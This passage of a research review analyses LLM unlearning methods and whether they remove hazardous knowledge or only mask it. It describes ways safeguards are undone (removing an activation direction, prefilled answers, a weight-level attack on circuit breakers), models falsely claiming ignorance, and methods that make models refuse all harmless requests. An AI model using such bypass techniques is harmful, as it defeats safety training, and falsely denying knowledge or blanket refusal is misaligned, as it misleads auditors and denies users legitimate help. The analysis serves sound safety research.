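Le's control with general harmful requests tests whether the detector responds to danger of any kind. If it did, those requests should also have triggered the junk, and a direction extracted from them should have worked about as well as the others. Removing that direction recovered only about 27% of the biology gap, and adding it to the original model barely produced junk-like activations. General collections of harmful requests usually include some about hacking and weapons, which might explain the partial recovery.

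There is stronger evidence that the subject matter of a request triggers the gibberish. RMU models did worse on unrelated questions when "SARS-CoV-2" appeared among the answer options, and Dang and colleagues found that this effect grew as they raised c, the intended size of the scrambled activations. After RMU, Zephyr-7B also lost most of its knowledge of introductory virology, which is harmless.

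Łucki and colleagues informally tried rewording hazardous prompts to avoid keywords and translating them into less common languages. Neither helped much, so the detector doesn't seem to be a simple list of words. But when they altered how the hazardous terms were written, the RMU model scored within 2.2 points of the original model on the same altered biology questions, which a human reader would consider as dangerous as before. The detector seems to respond to the subject, but only if the text presents it in a form the early layers can detect.

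When plotted, the model's activations for WMDP questions were almost completely separate from those for Wikipedia text. But the two groups also differ in topic and format, so the separation isn't evidence that the model detects hazardous content.

A better comparison would use harmless questions on an unlearned subject, and WMDP contains some. Easley and Farquhar (2025) audited a sample of 128 WMDP cybersecurity questions for *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment*, which proposes a rival unlearning method. Human raters judged that 20 of them did not test dangerous knowledge. These include questions about which command changes a file's permissions and which of several tools compresses files. If the sample is representative, about 300 of the 1,987 cybersecurity questions are harmless.

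A model that forgot only dangerous knowledge would therefore score above 25%. Easley and Farquhar worked out the range for Gemma 2 9B, which originally got 58% of the questions right. If it guessed on the 108 dangerous questions and kept its usual accuracy on the other 20, it would score

(0.25 × 108 + 0.58 × 20) / 128 ≈ 30%

If the model got all 20 harmless questions right, it would score about 37%. The paper's own RMU version of the model scored about 34%, in the middle of this range. The same calculation for Zephyr-7B gives a minimum of 28.0%, and its RMU version scored 28.2%.

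These totals are equally consistent with a detector that responds only to dangerous questions and one that responds to every question about computing but misses a few at random. Easley and Farquhar don't report whether RMU models get the 20 harmless questions right, which we would need to know to tell the two apart. The audit does show that a low WMDP score can include the loss of harmless knowledge.

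Detecting a subject is also different from recognizing the right answer to a question about it. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (Dingeto, 2026) tested for recognition by giving models a question with its answer options and reading from their activations which option they treated as correct. When eight models were instructed to hide answers they knew, this method still identified the right option with an accuracy of 0.70 to 0.87, compared with 0.28 to 0.40 for questions they couldn't answer. After unlearning, accuracy fell to about the level for unknown questions, most completely after RMU. An RMU model's activations thus react strongly to a hazardous subject but no longer show which answer is right, at least until someone removes the junk.

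None of these experiments compared the gibberish from a dangerous request with the gibberish from a harmless request on the same subject. Since the underlying information mostly survives, the two requests might still produce distinguishable activations.

### Unlearning or a robust refusal

RMU may not count as unlearning if it detects a subject and then disrupts the reply. A WMDP co-author raised this in the comments under Arditi and Chughtai's post, asking whether RMU might be better described as a form of "robust refusal". The commenter noted that fine-tuning on a little unrelated text could also recover the WMDP score, and suggested the term "circuit breaking", the name of a later method that extends RMU's approach to a wider range of harms.

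The commenter thought the original paper paid less attention to this weakness because it focused on models with private weights. In a later comment, someone from the WMDP side added that the paper had acknowledged and tested the weakness to attackers with full access.

The reply on the post's behalf defended a distinction between refusal and unlearning. It compared refusal to a classifier in front of the model, which a jailbreak can fool, while unlearning and circuit breaking aim to interfere with the model's ability to answer. The reply presented this as a personal way of thinking, not an established definition.

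By that standard, the removal experiments indicate that RMU is closer to refusal than its name suggests, because the model detects hazardous requests and retains the ability to answer them. A model retrained without the hazardous texts would have no junk direction to remove.

RMU behaves differently from refusal training under attack, however. Giving a model the start of an answer often gets around a refusal, because the model tends to continue as if it had already agreed. When Łucki and colleagues gave the RMU model the beginnings of correct answers, its text still broke down. They also trained a version of Zephyr-7B to refuse questions on the same subjects. Reading answers directly from that model's inner layers gave a biology score of up to 48.2%, compared with 31.8% for RMU. Removing a direction at each layer raised the refusal-trained model's score to only 50.7%, compared with 64.7%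 for RMU. RMU is therefore easier to undo for someone who can change the activations, even though its answers are harder to read from the inner layers.

Dingeto's results also give some reason to distinguish RMU from circuit breaking. In a circuit-broken version of Gemma-2-9B, the activations still showed which answer was right. But that model came from research on hiding abilities that the right prompt can bring back, so the contrast may reflect how its makers built it as much as circuit breaking in general.

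"Robust refusal" is also a misleading label for the replies, since an RMU model would probably write gibberish to both the burglar and the locked-out owner.

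## Nine unlearning methods tested on whether the model declines or admits ignorance

Gu and colleagues put about 1,200 open-ended questions on hazardous biology to models unlearned with nine methods, and counted how often each model declined to answer or admitted that it didn't know. Models rarely did so unless they had extra training in declining. But the original model rarely declined either, which greatly weakens the evidence that unlearning removed refusals.

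The study counts a model as honest if it tells the user when it has lost some knowledge and sticks to this when asked again. A model fails if it makes up a substitute for the missing fact, gives the forgotten answer, or admits ignorance and then takes it back.

### Three families of methods

Three of the nine methods randomize what happens inside the model on hazardous text. RMU pushes activations toward a fixed random vector. BLUR is a variant of RMU designed to better protect the model's other abilities, and ME+GD trains the model to spread its next-token predictions as evenly as possible.

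Five methods use gradient ascent, which is ordinary training in reverse. Ordinary training raises the probability p(y|x) that the model gives to a text y following a prompt x. Gradient ascent lowers it for the forget set by minimizing

L_GA = average of log p(y|x)

Halving a probability lowers this loss by 0.69, no matter how small the probability already is. Training can therefore keep lowering the probability indefinitely, which can ruin the model.

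Negative preference optimization (NPO) is a gentler version. It compares the model's probability with the probability p₀ that the original model gave to the same text:

L_NPO = (2/β) · average of log(1 + (p/p₀)^β)

Gu and colleagues argue that this loss is unbounded too, but the formula doesn't support that. As p shrinks, the loss approaches zero and the push weakens, though it may weaken very slowly. With β = 0.1, a text that has become a million times less likely still gets about 40% of the initial push. This could be why NPO did so much damage in practice. Zephyr-7B got 1,591 general-knowledge questions right before NPO and 53 after it, and it then failed every test of following instructions.

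The ninth method, IDK+AP, trains the model to give a stock reply. Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, built it from two terms. The first, called IDK for "I don't know", raises the probability of a stock reply y′ to questions from the forget set:

L_IDK = −average of log p(y′|x)

On its own, this could teach the model to give the stock reply to everything. The second term, answer preservation, applies to harmless questions with a known answer y:

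L_AP = (1/β) · average of log(1 + (p(y′|x)/p(y|x))^β)

It is small when the model considers the real answer much more likely than the stock reply.

### Counting rejections

Gu and colleagues drew their open questions from the WMDP biology set. They asked each question once with an ordinary system prompt (a standing instruction placed before the user's message) and once with a prompt telling the model to refuse if it didn't know the answer or wasn't confident. A program counted a reply as a rejection if it contained a phrase such as "I don't know" or "unable to answer", a word such as "sorry" or "unclear", or a sentence starting with "No".

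GPT-4.1-mini labeled 4,000 replies from four unlearning methods to check the program that detects rejections. The program found 90.6% of the replies that GPT-4.1-mini labeled as rejections and wrongly flagged 2.3% of the others.

After each rejection, Gu and colleagues asked the model, "Are you really sure you don't know the answer to this question?" The model had to answer yes or no, and it passed if it answered yes or declined again. The table gives Zephyr-7B's results as percentages of all questions, except in the last column, which gives percentages of the first rejections. "IDK training" means IDK+AP, and ReVa is a method that Gu and colleagues propose.

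| Version of Zephyr-7B | Declined at first | Declined and passed the follow-up | Share of first rejections that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.85 | 1.53 | 83 |
| RMU | 1.36 | 0.19 | 14 |
| BLUR | 8.76 | 6.64 | 76 |
| ME+GD | 3.58 | 3.10 | 87 |
| RMU, then IDK training | 63.41 | 26.17 | 41 |
| RMU, then ReVa | 60.86 | 45.42 | 75 |
| BLUR, then ReVa | 64.31 | 63.00 | 98 |

The program counted 1.36% of RMU's replies as rejections, compared with 1.85% of the original model's. On 1,200 questions, that is a difference of about six replies, which could easily be chance, so RMU's low rate is not good evidence that the model lost the ability to decline. Both rates are also below the program's error rate. If it mistakenly flagged 2.3% of replies as rejections, it would report about 28 rejections from a model that never declined, compared with about 22 for the original and 16 for RMU.

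The original model had little reason to refuse these exam questions, because they state no harmful aim. It also knew many of the answers, so it had less reason to admit ignorance. To test whether RMU removes refusals, researchers would have to start with requests that the original model refuses, as Li and colleagues did with their two prompts for Yi-34B.

The RMU result counts against the idea that the model can identify what it has forgotten. After RMU, a model gets most of these questions wrong, so one that reported its knowledge accurately would admit ignorance far more often than the original. The RMU model's rate of admitting ignorance stayed low even when the system prompt told it to refuse if unsure.

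The evidence that models lose the ability to decline is better for gradient ascent. Gu and colleagues repeated part of the study on a second model, which they call Llama-3-8B in one place and Qwen3-8B in another. The original version declined 5.92% of the questions (about 70), while the four gradient-ascent versions declined between 0% and 0.21% (three at most). But these four versions had lost much more than the ability to decline. One of them answered two general-knowledge questions correctly, compared with 1,720 for the original.

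### What the trained replies say

The rejection rate counts both statements of ignorance and refusals that cite danger. The distinction matters a great deal for the version of RMU with "I don't know" (IDK) training, because that training didn't necessarily teach the model to say "I don't know".

To make the training data, Gu and colleagues had a larger model, Qwen3-32B, turn biology papers into questions that could test knowledge of biological weapons. They paired these questions with ten stock replies, two of which they give as examples. One is "I cannot provide information about biological weapons or bioterrorism," and the other also declines to discuss the subject. Both read as refusals, and neither mentions a lack of knowledge.

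A model trained this way might decline 63.41% of WMDP questions by saying that they concern bioweapons, but that wouldn't by itself show that it recognizes hazards. The examples it had to answer normally in training were general-knowledge questions rather than harmless questions about viruses or bacteria, so it could learn to give the bioweapons reply to anything that sounds like microbiology. The study doesn't check for this by testing harmless microbiology questions.

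The follow-up question also suits admissions of ignorance better than refusals. If a model declines because the subject is dangerous, and the user asks whether it is really sure it doesn't know the answer, "No" would be a sensible reply, since the model never claimed not to know. The scoring would still count that reply as abandoning the rejection. The fall from 63.41% to 26.17% might therefore come partly from such refusals, and some of it might even come from models that meant "No, I don't know." Without a breakdown of the replies, it is hard to tell how much of the fall is real inconsistency.

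IDK training without RMU shows more clearly that a model can decline without having forgotten. On the second model, IDK+AP raised the rejection rate from 5.92% to 15.01%, but accuracy on the multiple-choice questions fell only from 71.09% to 70.70%. Gu and colleagues call such rejections "shallow and deceptive". "Deceptive" fits if the model claims ignorance, but a model that says it can't discuss bioweapons is refusing much as a chat model normally would, which doesn't imply that it lacks the knowledge.

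Fan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope*, found a similar split between choosing an answer and writing one. They tested twelve methods on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and measured how often a written reply implied the correct answer. IDK+AP, which trains the model to decline with a stock reply, lowered this rate from 70% to 7%, but methods of this kind generally lowered multiple-choice accuracy less than the others did.

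### ReVa

ReVa starts from a model that has already undergone RMU. It keeps RMU's loss but replaces the random vector u in the target with another vector, r:

L_ReVa = average of ‖h(t) − c · r‖²

Here r is an activation that the model produces when it is about to admit ignorance. To obtain it, Gu and colleagues wrote 20 questions that no model could answer, such as how many neurons are in the brain of a particular John Smith, born in Springfield, Illinois, in 1990. They used the system prompt to instruct the model to say "I don't know" rather than invent something. They then recorded the activations at the last token before each reply and averaged them across the questions.

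Training then lasts at most 150 steps, with the usual penalty for changing activations on Wikipedia text. Gu and colleagues compared four layers and got the best results at layer 18. The whole procedure took about six minutes, compared with three and a half hours for IDK+AP.

The change of target probably explains why the model writes sentences again. RMU's random vector is unlike anything the later layers normally receive. The ReVa target is 0.8 times an average of real activations, and Gu and colleagues mention no other rescaling. The later layers should therefore process it much as they process the question about John Smith.

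This procedure doesn't refer to danger, since the 20 questions are harmless and the target is the same for every hazardous text. Lim and colleagues found that a direction taken from unanswerable questions made Llama 3.1 say it didn't know, while one taken from harmful requests made it refuse. If ReVa follows that pattern, most of its rejections should be statements of ignorance. A model made to forget the Pellin padlock this way would probably tell both the burglar and the locked-out owner that it doesn't know how the padlock works.

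The vector r may also represent more than ignorance. Unlike Lim and colleagues, Gu and colleagues didn't subtract the activations for answerable questions, so their average includes whatever else the 20 prompts had in common, such as the long instruction to be honest.

ReVa worked only after RMU or a similar method. Applied directly to the original Zephyr-7B at layer 18, it gave a rejection rate of 2.43% and left WMDP accuracy almost unchanged at 64.73%. Gu and colleagues conclude that aligning a model with ignorance is superficial unless the knowledge is removed first. But since neither accuracy nor the rejection rate changed much, the training may have had almost no effect on the original model. Longer or stronger training would be needed to tell which explanation is right.

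Even after RMU, the model rejected fewer questions as the questioning continued. In a longer test with paraphrased follow-up questions, ReVa's rejection rate fell from 63.98% in the first round to 51.52% in the second and 25.49% in the fifth. A user who kept asking would therefore get some other kind of reply to most of the questions. The study doesn't report whether those later replies were correct, so they may have been useless to an attacker.

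### A false "I don't know" in multiple choice

Gradient-ascent models often appear to admit ignorance on multiple-choice questions, but they also choose an irrelevant answer put in the same position. When Gu and colleagues added "I don't know" as option E, these models chose it far more often than the others did. They kept choosing option E after the researchers replaced its text with "I like the weather in California." On the second model, the NPO version chose "I don't know" 71.01% of the time and the weather sentence 71.12% of the time.

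Another version, NPO+SAM, chose E 57.14% of the time with either text, with a standard deviation of 49.49 points across prompt formats. The paper lists seven formats, and a model that chose E on every question in four of them and on none in the other three would produce exactly these two numbers. If that is what happened, the prompt format alone determined whether NPO+SAM chose E.

As a further check, Gu and colleagues shuffled the extra option among positions A to E. The table gives the percentage of questions on which each model chose it.

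| Model | "I don't know" | Weather sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 9.87 | 3.69 |
| RMU | 18.32 | 15.51 |
| NPO | 19.24 | 17.65 |
| SimNPO | 20.77 | 19.87 |
| GradDiff | 19.71 | 17.88 |
| IDK+AP | 22.36 | 19.61 |

Random guessing among five options gives 20%, as does always choosing the letter E, because the extra option is in that position a fifth of the time. The gradient-ascent models' results are close to 20% for both texts, so these models show little sign of responding to the option's content. RMU does only slightly better, with a gap of 2.8 points between the two texts. The original model has the largest gap, and it rarely chooses a remark about the weather as the answer to a biology question.

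Fan and colleagues looked at the scores behind such choices in Llama-3-8B-Instruct. NPO had pushed the scores for A, B, C and D to similarly low values, and the highest-scoring tokens led to broken text. RMU left the scores closer to the original model's but changed the order of the four letters. If NPO has pushed down A to D, an extra letter that it didn't push down can outscore them.

*Leak@k* seems to contradict Gu and colleagues' result for RMU. Gu and colleagues' RMU version of Zephyr-7B chose "I don't know" only 8.79% of the time when it was option E. In *Leak@k*, the RMU version of the same model chose the added "I don't know" option 62.5% of the time, and the NPO version chose it 94.2% of the time.

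The scoring probably accounts for much of the difference. Gu and colleagues recorded which letter the model picked, whereas *Leak@k* ranked the options by the probability of their wording. A preference for the letter E therefore can't directly explain the *Leak@k* figures. A preference for any ordinary English sentence could, but *Leak@k* had no control like the weather sentence to test for it. *Leak@k* also didn't shuffle the options.

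*Leak@k* interprets NPO's 94.2% as a sign of excessive forgetting, in which the model avoids the four original answers. Given what Gu and colleagues found, this is more plausible than self-knowledge. It is still unclear how to interpret RMU's 62.5%, because they tested the weather sentence only with letter scoring.

### Fabricated answers and gibberish from the same method

Gu and colleagues describe RMU models as inventing facts, whereas most earlier accounts say they produce gibberish. Their main example is a question about Vioxx, a painkiller that its maker withdrew because of heart risks. The RMU model made up a description of the drug, while the NPO model repeated strange tokens.

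A difference between models is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Gu and colleagues downloaded their RMU version of Zephyr-7B from Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, and it may be the same version that responded to hazardous instructions with gibberish in *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow*.

The prompts differed more. A question about a withdrawn painkiller is much further from the forget set's papers on dangerous biology than the hazardous instructions were. It may therefore have triggered only a little of the noise that RMU adds to activations, enough to make the facts wrong while leaving the grammar intact. This explanation fits the advice about bacteria that Łucki and colleagues received, which began sensibly and broke down as hazardous words accumulated. It also fits the theory of Dang and colleagues, which predicts both wrong and nonsensical replies.

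Fan and colleagues' results show that the outcome can also fall between the two. Their RMU version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct replied to one WMDP question with "it is not the way it is added by someone", which is nearly grammatical English but meaningless. The NPO version replied by repeating "@nate". Both models had chosen the same wrong letter when given the multiple-choice options.

In their larger measurement, about 16% of the RMU model's written replies implied the correct answer, or 12% when GPT-4o-mini judged them. Gibberish can't imply a correct answer, so at least roughly that share of replies must have been intelligible, even though the model's multiple-choice accuracy had fallen to 27%. Fan and colleagues had put two sample answers in the prompt to show the model the right format, which may have helped it write proper sentences.

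The method of sampling tokens can also change the reply. *Leak@k* found almost no leaked knowledge when sampling from the RMU model mostly picked the most likely tokens. When sampling was more random, the chance that at least one reply leaked knowledge rose with the number of attempts. The same model and prompt may therefore produce nonsense on one attempt and a fluent sentence on another.

It is still unclear how common fabricated answers are. The rejection rate doesn't distinguish between gibberish, fabrications and correct answers, so the 98.64% of RMU replies that didn't count as rejections could be almost any mixture of the three. Testing whether prompts that trigger less junk produce more fluent falsehoods would require sorting a large sample of these replies by hand and measuring how much junk each prompt triggered.

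## Models unlearned toward a chosen reply: refusal or fluent text

RMU trains models toward a random target that does not specify a reply. ReVa replaces that target, which can turn gibberish into rejections. Other researchers have steered models on hazardous text toward refusal, an admission of ignorance, or the way a novice writes, or simply away from their original activations. The replies largely follow the target, so a refusal from one of these models may come from how it was trained rather than from recognizing danger.

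### Adding a concept or reversing it

In *Beyond forgetting*, Dang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) replaced RMU's random vector with one that represents a concept, such as refusal or the Japanese language. To find the refusal vector, they trained a linear classifier to tell harmful instructions from harmless ones using the model's activations at layer 7. The harmful instructions came from the public collection AdvBench, and the harmless ones from Alpaca, a set of everyday requests. The classifier's weights, scaled to length one, form the refusal vector w.

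Their first method, Representational Addition (RAd), trains the model to add w to its activations on the forget set. If h is a text's activation, averaged over its tokens, and h₀ is the original model's activation for the same text, the loss is

L_RAd = average over forget set of ‖h − (h₀ + c · w)‖² + α · average over retain set of ‖h − h₀‖²

The second method, Representational Ablation (RAb), has the same form, but the target for the forget set is

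h₀ − c · (h₀ · w) w

where h₀ · w measures how much of the concept the original activation contains.

Suppose w is (0, 1, 0) and two hazardous texts have the activations (1, 0, 2) and (0, 1, 3). With c = 5, RAd gives them the targets (1, 5, 2) and (0, 6, 3). RMU would have given both texts the same target. RAd preserves the difference between them, so any information about the two texts in the original activations could survive the training. RAb with c = 1 leaves the first activation unchanged, because it contains none of the concept, and moves the second to (0, 0, 3).

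But Dang and colleagues set c to 60 when they applied RAb to the refusal vector in Llama-3-8B, which would move the second text to (0, −59, 3). "Ablation" is a misleading name for this, since training pushes the activation far in the opposite direction.

### Refusing everything and refusing almost nothing

The table gives results for the chat version of Llama-3-8B, in percent. WMDP is the average of the biology and cybersecurity scores, and a dash marks a combination the paper doesn't report.

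| Version of Llama-3-8B | Harmless instructions refused | Harmful instructions refused | WMDP | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.8 | 98.1 | 58.7 | 63.8 |
| RAd, random vector | 4.8 | – | 34.0 | 62.7 |
| RAd, refusal vector | 100.0 | – | 31.8 | 62.5 |
| RAb, random vector | – | 98.1 | 57.5 | 63.4 |
| RAb, refusal vector | – | 1.9 | 38.4 | 55.1 |

RAd with the refusal vector made the model refuse every harmless instruction in the test, while RAb with the same vector nearly eliminated its refusals of harmful ones. The percentages fit a test of about 104 instructions of each kind, in which case the RAb model refused two harmful instructions and the original model refused 102. The effects on Zephyr-7B were smaller. RAd raised refusals of harmless instructions from 8.6% to 37.5%, and RAb lowered refusals of harmful ones from 90.3% to 49.0%.

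The random vector is a good control for RAd. It lowered the WMDP score about as much as the refusal vector did, but the model refused only 4.8% of harmless instructions, so forgetting alone doesn't explain the blanket refusals seen with the refusal vector.

It is a poor control for RAb, because RAb with a random vector barely unlearned anything. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a random direction is almost at right angles to any given vector. Dang and colleagues prove a bound on this: if activations have d entries, the cosine similarity between a random vector and a fixed one is between −ε and ε with a probability of at least

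1 − 2 · exp(−(d − 1) · ε² / 2)

With 4,096 entries and ε = 0.05, that is about 98.8%. The original activation therefore contains very little of the random direction, so RAb has little to remove. The refusal rate stayed at 98.1%, but training hardly altered this model, so the result can't show that a model keeps its refusals when it loses the hazardous knowledge. The RAd model with the random vector could have shown this, since its WMDP score fell to 34.0%, but the paper doesn't report how it responded to harmful instructions.

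It is also unclear what the RAb model wrote when it did not refuse. The scoring program only checked for stock refusal phrases, so the non-refusals could be helpful answers or broken text. The model's MMLU score of 55.1% suggests that it still functioned, so it may have helped with the harmful requests. If it did, a developer could use RAb to lower a model's WMDP score by 20 points and end up with a model that is more dangerous in most other respects.

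None of the refusal tests used WMDP questions. For those questions, Dang and colleagues had a larger model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, compare pairs of replies for grammar, regardless of whether they were true. RAd with a concept vector often produced more grammatical text on WMDP than RAd with a random vector, but less grammatical text on MMLU. The model thus seems to write better about the removed subject when the target is meaningful, but the comparison didn't test whether it refuses, admits ignorance or makes something up.

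### Why blanket refusal is not recognition

A model that refuses everything would refuse even to help with a birthday message, so its refusals don't show whether a request is dangerous. It would still look ideal on a test made up only of harmful requests.

Multiple-choice scores would not have shown the problem. The RAd model with the refusal vector declined every ordinary request in conversation, but it lost only 1.3 points on MMLU, so it could still choose the right answers to questions about law or history.

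Training was supposed to change the model's behavior only on hazardous text, but the retain set consisted of Wikipedia articles, so nothing in it preserved the model's replies to instructions. A small amount of the refusal vector may have spread to those replies, which could be enough to cause refusals in a model already prone to refusing. The other concepts spread too. After RAd with a vector for Japanese, Zephyr-7B used some Japanese in 50% of its continuations of everyday English passages. The original model and the random-vector version never did.

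It isn't clear whether the refusing model had come to treat everything as dangerous or had only become more inclined to refuse. The vector came from comparing harmful with harmless instructions, so it could represent harm, refusal or just the typical subjects of AdvBench. Asking the model whether harmless instructions could cause harm, as in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, would help distinguish these explanations.

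Training the model to refuse also left most of its knowledge intact. When Dang and colleagues removed the direction that training had added to Zephyr-7B's activations, the version trained with the refusal vector went from 26.2% to 62.5% on biology, compared with 63.9% for the original model. They acknowledge that their methods may only mask knowledge.

### LUNAR: moving facts to where the model declines

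A year earlier, Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *LUNAR*, had used a similar shift to make models decline politely. They start with reference prompts that the model already turns down. These can be harmful requests or questions about things that don't exist, such as the capital of a country whose name is a string of symbols. The shift is the difference between two averages:

r = average activation on reference prompts − average activation on forget set

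Training then moves each forget-set activation from h₀ to h₀ + r and leaves retain-set activations unchanged. *TULIP* (2026), a later unlearning paper, describes the same method with a coefficient c that scales r. In its basic form, LUNAR changes only one weight matrix in one layer.

In one test, researchers taught Llama-2-7B about invented contracts between invented companies, then asked for the date of a contract after unlearning. The model unlearned with LUNAR named both companies and replied that it could not determine the date. A model trained by gradient ascent made up a date. A model fine-tuned without the forgotten contracts, the usual standard for successful unlearning, also made one up. Leaving a fact out of a model's training doesn't make the model reply that it lacks the information, so a developer who wants that reply has to train for it separately.

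LUNAR also worked on facts from the models' original training, such as who wrote *Romeo and Juliet*. In three models, the replies no longer shared any words with the correct answers. Shen and colleagues also scored how closely each reply resembled a set of refusal phrases, with 1 being a perfect match. The three models' scores ranged from 0.67 to 0.69 with harmful reference prompts and from 0.63 to 0.71 with unanswerable ones.

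The scores are similar partly because Shen and colleagues chose the layer whose replies most resembled an apology for lacking the information and least resembled an objection on grounds of danger or ethics. A model trained with LUNAR can therefore say that it lacks the information even though training has moved its activations toward those for harmful requests, so the wording of a reply can be a poor guide to the model's internal state. This blurs the distinction that Lim and colleagues found between refusals and denials of knowledge.

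It also shows that a model can decline requests about harmless subjects, such as contract dates and Shakespeare. Shen and colleagues didn't use WMDP in their main experiments, and their retain data were other facts, not refusals of harmful requests, so those experiments don't establish whether a LUNAR model would still refuse to help someone build a bomb.

### ELM: writing like a novice

Erasure of Language Memory (ELM), the method that Gandikota and colleagues proposed as an alternative to RMU, specifies which words the model should prefer instead of which activations it should have. They put a hazardous text after a prefix such as "As an expert in bioweapons:" and record the probability the original model gives to each next token. Then they do the same with "novice" in place of "expert". The new target for a token x is

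P_target(x) ∝ P(x) · (P_novice(x) / P_expert(x))^η

where η sets the strength of the change. Suppose the original model gives a technical term a probability of 0.30 and the word "something" a probability of 0.10. With the expert prefix the probabilities are 0.60 and 0.05, and with the novice prefix they are 0.10 and 0.20. If η is 1, the term's new weight is 0.30 × 0.10/0.60 = 0.05, and the weight of "something" is 0.10 × 0.20/0.05 = 0.40. The vague word was a third as likely as the technical one and is now eight times as likely.

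Gandikota and colleagues set η to 500. If a token is just 10% more likely under the novice prefix than under the expert prefix, the formula, taken literally, multiplies its weight by about 5 × 10²⁰. At that strength, the target favors the tokens that sound least expert, almost regardless of whether they fit the sentence.

A second term in the loss keeps the model's predictions unchanged on unrelated text. Smaller models needed a third term to stay fluent. For this term, the researchers followed each hazardous prompt with a stock line saying that this is a harmful concept and suggesting a more enjoyable topic. They had the model continue the text under the novice formula, then trained it on the continuation. Without this term, the perplexity of Zephyr-7B's replies on the removed subjects rose from about 11 to 29.8, worse than after RMU, and the example reply printed in the paper was blank.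 Qwen2.5-32B and Llama-3-70B wrote fluently without the third term.

ELM's sample replies are loosely fluent and very odd. When asked about a common human virus, the model changed the subject to computer viruses and video games, and at one point wrote "does the novice writer really not know". It answered a question about laboratory methods with a page of famous quotations attributed to "Einstein, probably" and others. When an automated attack tried to extract information about bioweapons, the model described a Japanese band. Gandikota and colleagues acknowledge that the text sometimes lacks coherence and suspect that the method changes probabilities too aggressively.

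Some replies mention danger. Asked about vaccine development, the model made a vague remark about viruses and added "This sounds too dangerous to pursue". Training had attached the line about a harmful concept to prompts from the forget set regardless of what the user wanted, so the warning is weak evidence that the model recognized a hazard. A student asking how vaccines work would probably get the same warning. The retain set contained unrelated text, with no harmless biology questions to serve as counterexamples. It also contained no refusals, so ELM did not specifically train the model to keep its existing ones.

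### Circuit breakers: keeping refusals in the retain set

In *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) extended RMU's approach from hazardous subjects to harmful replies in general. To better protect refusals, their method lets the model refuse as usual and scrambles its activations only if it starts to comply.

The loss for harmful text doesn't name a target. It penalizes any remaining similarity to the original activation:

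L_break = average of max(0, cos(h, h₀))

An activation that starts at (1, 0, 2) could satisfy this loss by moving to (2, 0, −1), which is at right angles to the original, or to many other points. Because the loss takes a maximum with zero, training stops pushing the activation further once it is at right angles to the original. A retain loss penalizes changes on other text. Training starts with all the weight on the first loss and ends with equal weight on both.

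The choice of data matters more for refusals. Zou and colleagues collected harmful requests together with replies that carried them out, then deleted the requests. If the requests had stayed in, training might have scrambled the refusing activations along with the harmful ones in a model that refuses well. The retain set included ordinary conversations and harmless requests that sound dangerous. For Llama-3, which already refused reliably, they also added refusals to the retain set.

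They report that these examples helped the model refuse correctly and preserved its general ability. Leaving them out made the model somewhat more resistant to attack but less capable. This trade-off is plausible because a retain set that includes refusals limits how far training can change how the model responds on harmful subjects.

On HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, Llama-3-8B complied with 12.4% before the training and 1.2% after it. When the researchers supplied the beginning of a harmful answer, the model complied with 84.9% before the training and 3.3% after it. An apology and a line of nonsense both count as safe, so the results don't show how often the model refused in plain words. The design suggests that the model would usually refuse a direct request, while a request that got past the refusal would trigger the scrambling and produce broken text.

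The 2024 robustness results for circuit breaking were probably too optimistic. *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* (Schwinn, 2024) modified one of the attacks, and the modified version succeeded every time. The attack alters the numerical form of the input, so it requires access to the model's weights. Circuit breaking is still the only method compared here whose training data explicitly include refusals that the model should keep.

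Zou and colleagues also suggested steering a model's activations on harmful text toward a refusal direction, instead of just away from their old values, but left this for others to try. RAd does roughly that, with Wikipedia as its only retain set, and it made Llama-3 refuse everything. Circuit breakers affected harmless requests much less, raising Llama-3's rate of unnecessary refusals on a sample of real user conversations from 2.2% to 6.2%. The two methods differ in too many ways to attribute this difference to the retain set alone, but an obvious next step is to add everyday instructions and harmless questions about the removed subject to RAd's retain set.

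### Refusals from outside the model's weights

A developer can also leave the wording of the refusal to a separate program. Zou and colleagues trained a small classifier to check the activations of an ordinary chat model as it wrote. If the classifier flagged any token as harmful, the program stopped the reply and displayed a refusal, so the user saw a clear message instead of an answer that turned into nonsense. Across five test conditions, this lowered Llama-3-8B's average rate of harmful answers from 32.6% to 6.8%, compared with 3.1% for circuit breakers. The attackers didn't know about the classifier, which made the test easier than real use would be.

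*ICCU* (Pan and Wang, 2026) leaves the model and its knowledge unchanged, so it is not unlearning in the sense of further training. Its system sorts the forget set into clusters and has a language model summarize each one as a written rule about what to refuse. If a question is close to any cluster, the system retrieves the relevant rules and asks a model whether one of them applies. With Llama-3-8B, it refused 96.8% of WMDP's biology questions, 97.1% of its cybersecurity questions and only 3.1% of MMLU questions. No unlearned model discussed so far combines such a high refusal rate on WMDP with so few refusals elsewhere.

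Even this result is better evidence that the system recognizes a subject than that it recognizes danger. In the sample that Easley and Farquhar audited, 15.6% of WMDP's cybersecurity questions were harmless. If the same share of the full set is harmless, a system that refused every dangerous question and no harmless one would refuse 84.4%. To reach 97.1%, it would also have to refuse at least 12.7 of the remaining 15.6 percentage points, or about four fifths of the harmless questions. Such a system would probably refuse a question about how to change a file's permissions.

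### What each reply gives the user

These papers score the text of the replies but don't measure how readers react to them, so choosing among the replies is largely a matter of judgment. It helps to consider people with a good reason to ask, such as a locked-out owner, because they will get the same reply the developer designed for burglars.

Gibberish at least doesn't mislead the user, who can see that something has gone wrong and won't try to follow it. But she can't tell whether the fault is in her question, the connection or the model, so she may waste time rewording a request that will never work. Broken text also looks like a malfunction to the developer's support staff, who may not know that unlearning caused it.

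Fluent, empty text is worse for her, even though it scores well on measures such as perplexity. ELM's digression about viruses was harmless because it was so strange. A model with the same gaps that wrote better could produce a plausible but wrong paragraph about padlocks. False leads could also waste a burglar's time, which is a security argument for this approach. But a method that misleads attackers by misleading everyone will mostly harm people with ordinary questions.

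The reply "I don't know how Pellin padlocks work" sends her to the manual or a locksmith, which is what she needs, but it may be false. The version of Zephyr-7B trained with the refusal vector recovered nearly all of its biology score once the researchers removed one direction, so a claim of ignorance from that model would describe its behavior rather than its knowledge. This hardly matters to most users, but it matters a good deal to an auditor who takes the reply as evidence that the knowledge is gone.

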